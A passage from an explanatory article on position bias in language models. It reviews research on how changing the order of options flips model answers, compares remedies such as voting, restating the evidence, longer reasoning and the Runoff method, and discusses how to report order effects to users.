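| Majority vote over six orders | 6 | 100% | 64.0% |

Paruchuri and colleagues consider the two-order check the best value, but its 64.8% accuracy excludes the fifth of questions it leaves unanswered. Counting those as wrong, they put accuracy at about 59%, lower than asking once. (Multiplying the averages in the table gives 52%, but the true figure can be higher if models give the same answer in both orders more often on the question sets where they are more accurate.) The check makes sense when a person or a stronger model can take over the unanswered questions. Otherwise, adding a third call answers every question with the same accuracy.

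The check also misses some unstable answers. For most of the text-based material, it caught 47% to 80% of the questions whose answers changed at least once across six orders.

Voting improves accuracy only when the model is right in most orders. On a question with two possible answers, a vote raises accuracy from 67% to 100% if the model is right in four of six orders, but lowers it from 33% to zero if the model is right in two. These gains and losses can largely cancel out across a test. For Laya, a vote over an average of 4.1 orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%.

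Voting across orders sometimes does worse than voting across repeated answers to one order. In Paruchuri and colleagues' comparison, repeating a single order did 5 to 11 points better when the material was a list of options. For evidence passages, voting across six different orders did as well or up to 9 points better.

Yin and colleagues suggest asking many times at a higher temperature, with the options in every order. They used this method to find real preferences behind the paint-colour choices. Weak preferences take many calls to detect. Distinguishing a true 60–40 preference from an even split takes about 200 replies, by a standard calculation.

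The method as designed requires setting the temperature, which users can't do with the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models that Paruchuri and colleagues used. Any preference the method recovers is also only the model's own and may be a poor guide to which option is better.

### Restating the evidence and reasoning for longer

Some remedies change the prompt instead of repeating it. Paruchuri and colleagues had the Gemini models rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On hard medical questions, this cut Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash 3's rose from 26% to 30%. On two sets of text questions where Pro seldom flipped, the rewriting changed its rate by one percentage point.

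Restating left the flip rate on visual mathematics questions unchanged at 29% for Pro and 35% for Flash, possibly because text can't fully replace an image. The restatement may also depend on order, because the model writes it after reading the material in one particular order.

Combining remedies raised the flip rate. When the researchers added a step that reconciled several passes over the medical evidence, Pro's flip rate rose from 18% to 29%, nearly cancelling the benefit of restating, and Flash's rose from 30% to 40%. Each test used only 50 or 100 questions, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain, but the results don't support combining prompt techniques.

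A short warning about order did no better. Across five models, adding one raised the flip rate by an average of 2 points.

Raising Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens lowered its flip rate on the hard medical questions from 41% to 28%, but made little difference on an easier academic test, where the rate was already around 10%. Longer reasoning costs more, so a developer would do best to reserve it for hard cases. Even there it may not help every model, since Qwen3-32B flipped more often as a judge when it reasoned.

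Guo and Vosoughi (2025), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, also found that prompting, step-by-step reasoning and training reduced order effects to varying degrees. They advise users to offer two choices instead of many where possible, keep prompts short and put crucial information first. The last suggestion uses the order effect instead of removing it, and works only if the user knows which information is crucial.

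### A runoff among the leading options

*Consider, Then Choose* proposes a method for decision models called Runoff, which removes the influence of option order without retraining. It works in two stages:

1. The model judges each option separately, as a yes-or-no question. Runoff converts the answers into probabilities and keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three.
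2. Runoff ranks these finalists by probability and has the model compare them in every rotation of that ranking. For finalists A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each finalist appears once in every position, and Runoff averages the results.

Neither stage uses the user's original order. Cyclic averaging, a common alternative, rotates the original list. It still depends on the starting order, because the rotations of ABC are different from those of ACB.

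On two open-weight models and five question sets, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of answers when the model saw a single list, 9.3% with cyclic averaging and none with Runoff. With 20 options, accuracy was 73.8% with Runoff, 74.5% with cyclic averaging and 73.0% with a single list. Runoff is faster than cyclic averaging on long lists because it compares only about four finalists. On the banking questions, which have 20 options, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with cyclic averaging.

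Runoff is weaker on questions that require reasoning, where the first stage sometimes eliminates the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 1.5 points below cyclic averaging with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points below with Gemma 4 12B. Two commercial models still had small flip rates, 0.9% for Jev and 1.4% for Mercury Decide, because they can return different probabilities for the same request.

The researchers also used Runoff to choose the actions of an agent that operates a computer. The agent completed 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 with one model, and 14 instead of 9 with another. These counts are too low to show a reliable improvement. A chatbot could follow the same two stages when giving advice, but the published tests cover only models that return a choice with probabilities.

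### Removing an order effect and reporting it

A model can have a flip rate of zero and still treat options unfairly. If a company sorted every list alphabetically before its model saw it, shuffling the original list would never change the answer. But if the model favoured the first option, it would now favour names early in the alphabet.

A simplified version of Runoff had a similar problem. It compared the finalists only once, in order of their first-stage probabilities. Its answers never flipped, but its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% for the full method. The researchers think accuracy fell because the model's position bias always favoured the finalist listed first.

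Removing position bias, even fairly, can hide useful information. If a parent is choosing between two almost equally suitable paint colours, a model that ignores order will recommend the same one every time, and the parent won't learn that the choice was close. Reporting the order effect keeps this information but leaves the bias in place.

Paruchuri and colleagues propose that developers publish flip rates alongside accuracy. None of the model cards they checked (developers' descriptions of a model and its test results) included flip rates. A published rate would help a company choose a model, but because it averages over many questions, a user couldn't tell from it whether a particular recommendation is stable.

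A system could test each recommendation and report how many orderings of the options produce it. Suppose a renter asks which of three flats to take. Three flats can appear in six orders, so the system asks the question once in each order, in separate conversations, and matches the answers by address. It might then report that Mill Road was recommended in five of the six orders and Park Street in the other.

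This figure reveals position bias, unlike agreement among repeats of one order. A model that always chose the first flat listed would recommend each flat in two of the six orders, because each flat comes first in two of them.

If five of six answers recommend Mill Road, that doesn't mean there is an 83% probability that it is the right choice. If Mill Road is the best flat, five of the answers are right. If Park Street is best, one is right, and if the third flat is best, none are. The count is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which flat is best.

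In Khan and L's results, Laya was right 78.6% of the time when it gave the same answer in every order they tried. On questions where its answer changed, its average accuracy was 41.6%. Agreement across orders therefore helped separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but the share of orders that gave an answer did not equal the chance that it was right.

The one answer that differed might also be due to chance, and repeating the question with the options in the same order would help to check this. With longer lists, the choice of which orders to test adds more uncertainty. Five flats can be listed in 120 orders, and if the model picks Mill Road in five of six orders chosen at random, Mill Road's share across all 120 could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

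A developer would need many similar questions with known answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be right when five of six orders agree on it. The estimate would be the share of majority answers that were right among the questions with that level of agreement, and it would apply only to that model and that kind of question. Choosing a flat usually has no known right answer, so the system should report how many orders agreed and leave out any percentage that a renter could mistake for the chance of making the right choice.
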